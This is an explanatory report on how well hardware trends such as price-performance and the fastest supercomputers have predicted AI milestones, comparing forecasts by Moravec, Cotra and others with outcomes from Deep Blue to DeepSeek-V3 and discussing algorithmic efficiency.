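| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s needed | Supercomputer | $1 million of ordinary computers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 | 15 years |
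| Individual neurons firing | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 23 years |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 35 years |
| Chemicals inside each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 43 years |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 | 90 years |

Each tenfold increase in the computing requirement takes 3.7 years on one trend and 6.4 on the other. The error from using the wrong trend therefore grows with the amount of computing the target needs.

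Part of the difference comes from budgets. The roadmap labels both sets of dates as the earliest year for $1 million, but the supercomputer dates match a starting point of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, the speed of Roadrunner, which the roadmap says cost about $100 million. By the roadmap's formula, $1 million bought only about 10^13 FLOP/s of supercomputer performance that year.

A simple rule converts such a difference in budget into time:

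**years gained = (years for price-performance to grow tenfold) × log₁₀(budget ratio)**

A budget 100 times as large brings the date forward by 2 × 3.7, or 7.4 years. So about half of the 15-year difference in the first row is due to the larger budget, and the rest to the supercomputer's better starting price and faster trend. The rule also means that a larger budget gains more time when the price of computing falls more slowly. The roadmap calculated that raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion would bring the dates forward by 11 years on supercomputers and 19 years on ordinary machines.

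In 2025, $1 million bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, before the cost of servers. If price-performance keeps growing 33% to 49% a year, the same sum will buy 10^18 FLOP/s in the early to mid-2030s. That is between the two forecast dates for that speed, 2019 for supercomputers and 2042 for ordinary computers.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The choice of metric also mattered within AI research. Moravec observed that AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, even though computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful. The machines in AI laboratories got much cheaper instead of more powerful.

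| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 |

Between the 1970s and 1990, a dollar came to buy about a thousand times as much speed, but the amount spent on each researcher's machine fell by about the same factor, so the machines stayed at about the same speed. Spending fell as US military funding shrank after the Vietnam War and was divided among more research groups. Once 1 MIPS cost $1,000, researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so from then on their machines improved as fast as price-performance did, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

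Anyone forecasting AI in 1960 from the price of computing would have expected three decades of rapid progress. Moravec attributed the poor progress that followed to a freeze in the computing power available to AI researchers. He also thought that programs that could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles appeared in the 1990s because researchers finally had faster machines.

In Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's argument made AI progress depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to any researcher. If it was the typical one, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best one, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had a faster machine before 1990, and Hanson thought that some had used the Connection Machine, a computer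 with thousands of small processors.

Moravec replied that, except in a few showcase fields such as chess, AI researchers had never had enough money for a real supercomputer. In 1992 he had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his workstation. He also admitted that some leading researchers had not wanted faster computers because they believed AI needed better theories.

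Moravec then made a small model of Hanson's proposal. In it, computing halves in price every year, and human-level AI needs a million times the power of a 1998 workstation. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would have enough power in year 20. If the same money went to 125 researchers, each with eight times as much computing, they would have it in year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Hanson pointed out that the model didn't include how many trials were necessary. If extra workers carried no penalty, he added, the best plan would be to stop research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

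### Who would pay?

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec pushed his predicted dates back by more than 40 years, mainly because he kept lowering his estimate of what anyone would spend. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could build a large enough computer in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. An essay from later that decade, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of a million and still argued that it could close in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo-scale project, and thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce the machine in about 20 years.

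That forecast was almost exactly right about the hardware. ASCI Red passed 10^12 operations per second in December 1996, but the weapons laboratory that owned it used it for physics rather than AI.

By 1998 Moravec had concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at lower cost. A machine with human abilities would make economic sense only when its "brain" cost about $1,000. Bostrom was less pessimistic, but he also expected AI researchers to lag up to ten years behind the fastest supercomputers, because those would go to other users.

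Instead, xAI spent an estimated $7 billion on the hardware for Colossus, which runs at two million times Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed.

Moravec's economic argument failed because it compared one computer with one worker. A developer can train a model once and sell copies of its work to millions of customers, which makes a very expensive computer worthwhile. Moravec described most of this in the same paper but did not apply it to the dates he forecast. He suggested that big computers at a factory might train robots and copy the results into cheap machines, and he guessed that the factory computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots.

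His date was roughly right, but for the wrong reason. AI did become widely useful in the 2020s, as he expected. But this happened because companies spent billions of dollars on training, and most people use AI through data centres, not on a $1,000 computer with the power of a brain. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 could also still prove close, even though his price curve was wrong.

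### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dealt with both of these problems in a long report in 2020. She forecast spending directly instead of choosing one price of machine, and she estimated the compute needed to train a model as well as to run it. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Someone could afford to train it once:

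**(operations per dollar) × (dollars spent on one run) ≥ (training compute needed with 2020 methods) ÷ (improvement in algorithms since 2020)**

She estimated the compute needed from six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", weighted by how plausible she found each one. Three of them assume a model that does about ten times as much computing per second as a brain. These three differ in how long the model has to act before it learns whether it did well, which she called the horizon.

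| Anchor | Weight | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a human brain computes by age 32 | 5% | 10^24, before an upward adjustment |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 20% | 10^30–10^33 |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes to days | 30% | 10^33–10^36 |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of days to years | 15% | 10^36–10^39 |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has information | 10% | Slightly more than the shortest horizon |
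| Everything that animal brains computed during evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | |

Ajeya Cotra's median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that her estimates of the computing needed spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the report should not make anyone much more certain about the date.

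Her other inputs are easier to check. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, compared them with actual outcomes over the next five years. The table combines the review's figures with others from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubled every 2.46 years from 2006 to 2021; faster since 2023 |
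| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | Training costs rose about 2.4-fold a year; Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on all its training in 2025 |
| Length of runs | Left out | Grew about 1.5-fold a year |
| Algorithms | About 30% better each year | About 200% better each year |

Cotra was therefore close on the hardware trend and on who would pay, the two inputs that most earlier forecasters had trouble with. Her main mistake was about algorithms. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition and lowered the rate of improvement it found, because she expected progress on transformative AI to be slower. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

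According to the review's figures, she expected computing and algorithms together to improve 3.6-fold a year, but they improved 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The faster rate also makes the uncertainty about biology less important, because crossing twenty orders of magnitude takes 19 years at 10.7-fold a year, compared with 36 years at 3.6-fold.

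According to the review, John Crox put updated growth rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and got a date of 2030. The review notes that this matches current opinion, but the forecast is not yet a success, since 2030 has not arrived and current opinion draws on much of the same data. The anchors also remain untested. According to the review, the highest and lowest cancel out, leaving a median close to that of a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. But that shows only that the extreme anchors did little harm, and the middle one could still be wrong.

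Critics had anticipated some of this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, citing the algorithm estimate as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said Cotra was overconfident because she used single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithms. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median the review now considers typical.

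In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. Her main reasons, none of which was a change in the price of computing, were a lower bar for what counted as transformative, more confidence that short horizons would be enough, and faster progress in AI than she had expected.

Other forecasters changed the hardware inputs and got a later date. In 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks estimated several of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* found that their median answers implied a date of about 2090. Most of the difference came from how fast they expected computing to get cheaper and spending to grow after 2025. The early evidence on spending is against them. Even Cotra had assumed that the cost of the largest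 training run would grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. The computing bills of Anthropic and OpenAI were still growing three- to fourfold a year in 2026, although those bills also cover serving customers.

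## Which hardware metric best predicted AI milestones?

The trend in the largest machines predicted the dates of six well-known AI milestones better than the trend in computing per dollar, but neither was accurate. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much computing each milestone would take would have been off by about six years on average using the largest machines, and by nearly ten using the computing a fixed budget could buy.

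### The milestones and the test

Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat champions at chess and Go. AlexNet recognised objects in photographs. GPT-3, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 are language models.

| Milestone | Hardware | Computing used | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 custom chess chips and 30 ordinary processors | 8 × 10^12 instructions per second | Never sold |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 consumer graphics cards for 5–6 days | 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP | $1,000 for the cards |
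| AlphaGo, 2016 | 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs during play | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s | At least $280,000 for the GPUs |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Nvidia V100s in a Microsoft cluster | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $4.6 million in rent |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90–100 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $63 million to over $100 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s for about two months | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.6 million in rent |

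Two hypothetical forecasters both know the third column in advance. One follows price-performance and asks when $1 million of chips would supply that much computing. The other follows peak capability and asks when the world's fastest machine would. Sandberg and Bostrom used the same $1 million budget in their 2008 roadmap, so it was not chosen to suit these cases.

For the trained models, both forecasters allow 100 days of training at 30% utilisation. For the two game-playing systems, they look at speed during play. Both know how the hardware trends turned out, so their errors come from the choice of metric, not from poor extrapolation. Dates after 2025 are based on assumed price-performance growth of 33% to 49% a year.

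| Milestone | Speed needed (operations per second) | $1 million of chips | Error | Fastest machine | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 8 × 10^12 | About 2005 | 8 years late | 2000 | 3 years late |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 1999 | 13 years early | 1995 | 17 years early |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2008 | 8 years early | 2008 | 8 years early |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2026 | 6 years late | 2018 | 2 years early |
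| GPT-4, 2023 | 8 × 10^18 | 2036–2041 | 13–18 years late | 2022 | 1 year early |
| DeepSeek-V3, end of 2024 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 2032–2034 | 7–9 years late | 2018 | 6 years early |

Dates based on the fastest machine are more accurate in four cases, and dates based on a fixed budget are more accurate in one, with a tie on AlphaGo. The fastest-machine dates are too early in every case except Deep Blue, which makes sense because somebody has to build a machine before anyone can use it for AI, and years may pass before anyone does. The fixed-budget dates range from 13 years early to 18 years late, so no simple correction would fix them.

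A different budget would not help much. With $100 million, the forecast for GPT-4 moves to about 2025, only two years late, but the forecast for GPT-3 moves to about 2008, 12 years early. No single budget could fit both AlexNet, which was trained on $1,000 worth of chips, and GPT-4, which was trained on around $375 million worth, at roughly $15,000 per chip.

The fastest-machine dates depend on the number format used to measure speed. From 2018 onwards, they are based on 16-bit speeds, which suit AI. A forecaster who used the 64-bit speeds in the TOP500 ranking would have expected a machine capable of training GPT-4 in about 2030, seven years late.

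### Deep Blue and the chess program that beat Kramnik

Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Each of its 30 processors controlled 16 chips that only searched chess positions, and together they examined about 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, estimates in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, which gives the 8 trillion instructions a second in the table. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, gives a lower chess speed of 3 trillion instructions a second, which would make the fastest-machine forecast only two years late.

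Deep Blue was an unremarkable computer for any task other than chess. Moravec rated its general-purpose speed at only a billion instructions a second, and according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, it ranked 259th on the TOP500 list of June 1997. Someone following that list would not have predicted the milestone, which IBM reached early by paying for chips that could only play chess.

Chess had attracted this kind of support for decades. Moravec's *AI's Sudden Boil* describes it as the main visible exception to the long period when AI ran at 1 MIPS, because computer companies lent their most powerful machines to chess for its prestige. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. IBM never sold Deep Blue, so it has no market price. The $5 million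 that Business Standard reported was the cost of staging the match.

Even so, IBM could have spent far more. Hsu wrote that a machine over a hundred times faster was possible with the same chips, since at least one computer of the same type had more than 4,000 processors. His team treated speed as secondary. An earlier Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1996 after he found gaps in its chess knowledge, so the team concentrated on putting more knowledge into the chips and making that knowledge easy to adjust between games.

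Nine years later, a world champion lost to a much cheaper computer. Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz in Bonn, in a match played from 25 November to 5 December 2006 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). He overlooked a checkmate in one move in a game that was heading for a draw, but a draw there would still have left him a point behind.

In the match, Deep Fritz ran on a server with two Intel processors, although accounts often say it ran on an ordinary PC. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, says the server searched 9.46 million positions a second. That was about twice as fast as a good home computer of the time. Coding Horror's *Chess* measured 4.45 million on a newly built PC with an Intel Core 2 Duo.

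Deep Fritz therefore won while searching about a twentieth as many positions as Deep Blue. A forecaster who expected this milestone only once cheap computers matched Deep Blue's speed would have predicted it much too late. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, CPU performance per dollar grew about 28% a year from 2005 to 2015 on work that several cores could share. At that rate, a home PC in 2015 would still have had only a fifth of Deep Blue's speed.

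Cheap hardware brought champion-level chess to everyone only because better programs needed much less computing power. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, could play at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. In 2009, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

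### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which gamers could buy for $499 each. Each card had a theoretical speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, five and a half days of training on both cards comes to about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

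Sequoia, the fastest supercomputer in mid-2012, was about 5,000 times as fast as the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet. At the same utilisation, it could have done AlexNet's training arithmetic in a minute and a half. Since about 1995, supercomputers had been fast enough to train AlexNet in 100 days, so their speed did not determine when it was trained.

One project that year did use far more hardware. A Google team trained a network on 16,000 processor cores for three days, and it learned to detect cats in still images from YouTube. Within about a year, researchers at Stanford were training networks of similar size on three computers with graphics cards. The bigger machine gave Google only a short lead because graphics cards were much better suited to the work.

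The price forecaster is much more accurate with a budget close to what the researchers spent. Graphics chips costing $1,000 were fast enough by about 2007, when Nvidia released software that let programmers use them for general calculations. That forecast is five years early, compared with 13 for the million-dollar budget. Some of the remaining delay was due to data, because the ImageNet collection, which supplied the 1.2 million labelled training images, first appeared in 2009.

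### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The speed in the table assumes that each of its 280 GPUs ran at about 5 trillion FLOP/s, which was typical of the best cards at the time.

Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but this is probably too high. They count Deep Blue's 480 chess chips as 480 processors on 30 chips, and assume that each of AlphaGo's chips also held 16 processors. They also add 48 TPUs, Google's AI chips, to AlphaGo's CPUs and GPUs, although the two counts come from different publications and may describe the same system twice. Comparing operations per second gives a ratio of a few hundred. Thompson and colleagues also call their figure rough, but they think it may be too low because a single TPU contains about 65,000 multiplying units.

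Both forecasters would have expected AlphaGo in 2008. The developers of MoGo, then one of the best Go programs, ran it on supercomputers that year, and Thompson and colleagues found a peak in the cost of Go hardware for the same year. But no program beat a professional without a handicap until AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui in 2015. The Go programs of 2008 lacked the deep neural networks that AlphaGo used to choose moves and judge positions, and more hardware could not make up for that.

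Spending still mattered once the method existed. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo's hardware cost more than any earlier Go program's, and few university groups could have afforded it. This advantage had faded by May 2017, when a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, on a single machine with four TPUs. Concentrated spending probably brought the Go milestone forward by a year or two, much less than the eight-year error in either forecast.

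### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The cloud company Lambda estimated that renting this much computing would cost $4.6 million. Finishing in the 100 days that the test allows would take about 970 V100s, which cost nearly $10 million to buy. OpenAI had access to many more, since Microsoft had built it a machine with 10,000 GPUs.

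OpenAI has not disclosed what hardware it used to train GPT-4. The figures in the table come from SemiAnalysis, which reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s at around a third of their theoretical speed. SemiAnalysis's cost estimate of $63 million assumes a price of about $1 per chip-hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training had cost more than $100 million, but he did not say what that included.

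GPT-4 took about 68 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and came out less than three years later. Over that time, price-performance growth of 33% to 49% a year would have made computing only two to three times cheaper, which is a fifth to a quarter of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. The assumption of a fixed budget fails most clearly in these two cases, because OpenAI's spending was growing much faster than hardware was improving.

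The fastest-machine forecast for GPT-4 is only one year early, the best result in the test. This is partly because OpenAI's clusters were among the largest AI machines in the world. The size of the largest machines was a poor guide to upcoming AI training in 1995 or 2008, but it becomes a good one once AI developers buy those machines themselves.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually detailed figures for DeepSeek-V3. Full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export limits. Pre-training, the main stage of learning from text, took 2.664 million of those hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, full training cost $5.576 million.

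DeepSeek's report states that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the chips. At about $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $60 million to buy. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent more than $500 million on GPUs in all. The published figure is therefore roughly the cost of renting the hardware for the final run, if the developer already knew exactly what to do.

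DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and performed at least as well on many benchmarks. It is a test of how soon a developer spending less can catch up, which price-performance ought to predict better than it predicts new records. But if GPT-4 cost $63 million to train in 2022, cheaper computing alone would not have cut that to $5.6 million until about 2028 to 2031, and DeepSeek-V3 reached that cost at the end of 2024.

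The two cost estimates differ by a factor of 11. DeepSeek needed 6.4 times less computing, and each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much computing, so lower prices account for only about a quarter of the saving on a logarithmic scale. That share is rough because both costs rest on assumed rental prices. Even so, a forecaster who relied on hardware prices would have predicted that DeepSeek could catch up at least three years too late.

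### How much did cheaper hardware contribute between AlexNet and GPT-3?

Training compute grew about 700,000-fold from AlexNet to GPT-3, or by 5.85 powers of ten in eight years. If a dollar bought ten times as much computing by the end, cheaper hardware contributed one of those powers of ten:

**share from cheaper hardware = log₁₀(10) / log₁₀(700,000) = 1 / 5.85 = 17%**

The tenfold figure is the least certain input. Epoch AI found that, for chips used in machine learning, 32-bit operations per dollar grew tenfold every seven years, with an interval of five to nine years. The 16-bit matrix units in newer chips add roughly another factor of ten.

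| Assumption | Gain in computing per dollar | Share from cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The actual chips, GTX 580 and V100 | 4 times | 10% |
| Tenfold every nine years | 8 times | 15% |
| Tenfold in eight years | 10 times | 17% |
| Tenfold every seven years | 14 times | 20% |
| Tenfold every five years | 40 times | 27% |
| Tenfold every seven years, plus tenfold from 16-bit matrix units | 140 times | 37% |

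The first and last rows both include the gain from 16-bit matrix units, but their results differ widely. The V100 was about 80 times as fast as the GTX 580, but at around $10,000 it cost 20 times as much, so the higher price offset most of the gain in speed. The last row shows what a buyer would have gained if prices had followed the 32-bit trend and the matrix units had added nothing to the price. The first row is closer to what developers experienced, although it compares a consumer card with a datacentre chip, which has more memory and better connections to other chips.

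Errors in the compute estimates affect the result much less. If the AlexNet estimate is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the 17% changes by about one percentage point. Starting from a training run ten times as large would raise it to 21%. In every case, most of the growth came from using more chips for longer.

### Performance and computing in five fields

Both forecasts in the test are based on the computing that was available, whereas Thompson and colleagues studied the computing people actually used in five fields with long performance records.

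| Field | Effect of ten times more computing | Variation in performance that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

(Elo is a rating system in which a player rated 100 points higher can expect to score about 64% against the weaker one.)

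In all five fields, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing. In chess, for example, each further gain of 242 points needed ten times as much computing as the one before. Chess programs used 38% more computing each year on average. By this estimate, that would add 34 points a year, and they actually improved by about 38.

The results for protein folding and oil are weaker than the percentages suggest. Only five protein-folding systems had usable data. The researchers wanted to compare four oil companies, but only BP's data were reliable enough, and they first adjusted those data to remove the effect of drilling getting harder every year.

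A bigger difficulty is that computing and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a regression of performance on computing will attribute gains from better algorithms to computing. In chess, the study attributes only 12% of the variation to anything other than computing, but Stockfish's performance on a 1994 PC shows that better programs were worth about a hundredfold increase in computing.

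Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing improves results. Weather forecasters, for instance, run a model for longer than they normally could and check whether its predictions improve. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed, close to the study's figure. DeepMind also found that a version of AlphaGo with 176 GPUs rated 250 points higher than the same program with eight, or about 190 points per tenfold increase in GPUs.

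The two Deep Blue matches allow another rough check. The 1997 machine was twice as fast as the 1996 one, which should have been worth about 73 Elo points. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 and lost the second 3½–2½, a swing of about 180 Elo points in Deep Blue's favour. Extra speed would then explain about 40% of the improvement. The rest would come from better chess knowledge, Kasparov's form and luck, which could account for a lot with only six games in each match.

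These experiments confirm that computing improves performance, but the gain they show in games is closer to 200 points than 242. Some of the difference is probably algorithmic progress that the regression included in its estimate of computing's effect.

### How far six cases can carry the conclusion

Price-performance predicts milestones reasonably well when researchers buy their own hardware on small budgets, as with AlexNet. It also helps explain the spread of strong chess programs, although it improved too slowly to predict that spread. Concentrated spending fits GPT-3 and GPT-4 best. It fits Deep Blue if spending on special chips counts, and it fits AlphaGo only in that DeepMind outspent its rivals once the right method existed.

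The amount of computing that developers used is a better guide to performance than either trend, but nobody knows that amount in advance. The test gave it to both forecasters, so real forecasts would have been worse. Underestimating that amount tenfold would shift the forecast date by six to eight years on the price trend, and by two and a half years on the trend in leading AI supercomputers.

Even training compute now predicts performance less reliably than it used to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers also improve models by using more compute when the model answers a question and by training on data that other models generate. Some of the strongest models of 2026 used only modest training compute.

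The score of four to one in favour of the largest machines is weak evidence by itself. If the two metrics were equally good, one or the other would win at least four of the five decided cases by chance about 38% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because one company trained both GPT models with similar methods, and DeepSeek built on published work in the same line of research.

The choice of cases also favours peak capability, because people remember the first system to reach a milestone, and that system often had the most money behind it. A list of failures would include large machines that achieved little for AI, such as the supercomputers that ran MoGo. A list of the dates when students or small companies could first reach the same milestones would favour price-performance.

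The size of the errors is more informative than the score. A forecast based on a fixed budget of $1 million misses GPT-4 by at least 13 years, more than any plausible error in the hardware figures could explain. This is good evidence against using price-performance alone to predict when a capability will first appear when developers' budgets are growing quickly. The evidence for using the largest machines instead is weaker, because their good results come from two models made when AI developers were already buying machines of that size.

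## Why have AI capabilities risen faster than either hardware metric?

AI developers have learned to get much more capability from each operation, and neither hardware metric measures that. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. An updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 two years later, although DeepSeek had trained the original version with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

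Progress has also sped up in a way that hardware does not explain well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

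### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better model designs, training data and training methods all improve it. To compare models trained with different methods, researchers use effective compute, the amount of computing that older methods would have needed for the same result:

**effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year**

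Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it trains another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using new methods that need only a sixth as much computing. The second model's effective compute is 6 × 3 × 10^25, or 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A rival that stayed at 10^25 FLOP but adopted the new methods would reach 6 × 10^25, twice what the larger run would have reached with the old methods.

Efficiency is harder to measure than price-performance or spending because developers rarely repeat old methods at the scale of their newest models, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs or compare released models.

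### Cheaper to train and cheaper to run

The costs of training and running a model can fall at different rates. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with about six for training. A developer that halves a model's parameters and doubles its training text spends the same on training, but half as much on each token the model produces.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the improvement in training. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have often taken different tests. The researchers got around this with item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies the scoring of many exams. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, it puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. The basic equation is:

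**expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))**

Here s is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. With every model on the same scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability was falling about sixfold a year, twice the rate that the 2026 review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast used.

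Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. They collected the lowest prices on offer for each model between April 2024 and October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark. They then fitted an equation in which the logarithm of the resulting price depends on the model's score and the date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

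Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

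Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a higher figure, with the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop that was far faster than the average.

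| Source | What got cheaper | Fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given ability | About 6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a model at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same, without hardware prices and competition | About 3-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | About 13-fold |

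Only the first row measures training, so only that row belongs in the formula for effective compute. The 13-fold figure measures monetary cost, so it reflects both cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

All the running-cost figures depend heavily on the level of performance. On the same kind of science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They had just 21 data points for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, which was too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress. When they included models that were not the best value for their score, prices fell only about half as fast.

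### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the recent growth in AI capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress, although he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026). Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to estimate it, and Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high.

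According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many of the models used "considerably less" compute, and Anthropic later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

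For comparison, 10^26 FLOP is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4. If the compute of the largest runs had grown 4.4-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would have reached about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2026, or 18 times as much. (10^26 FLOP is also the threshold in SB 53, a California AI law, so the disclosure matters to regulators too.)

A run of that size is also cheap by Anthropic's standards. It would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $190 million at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour. Based on the figures in Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 50 times that amount.

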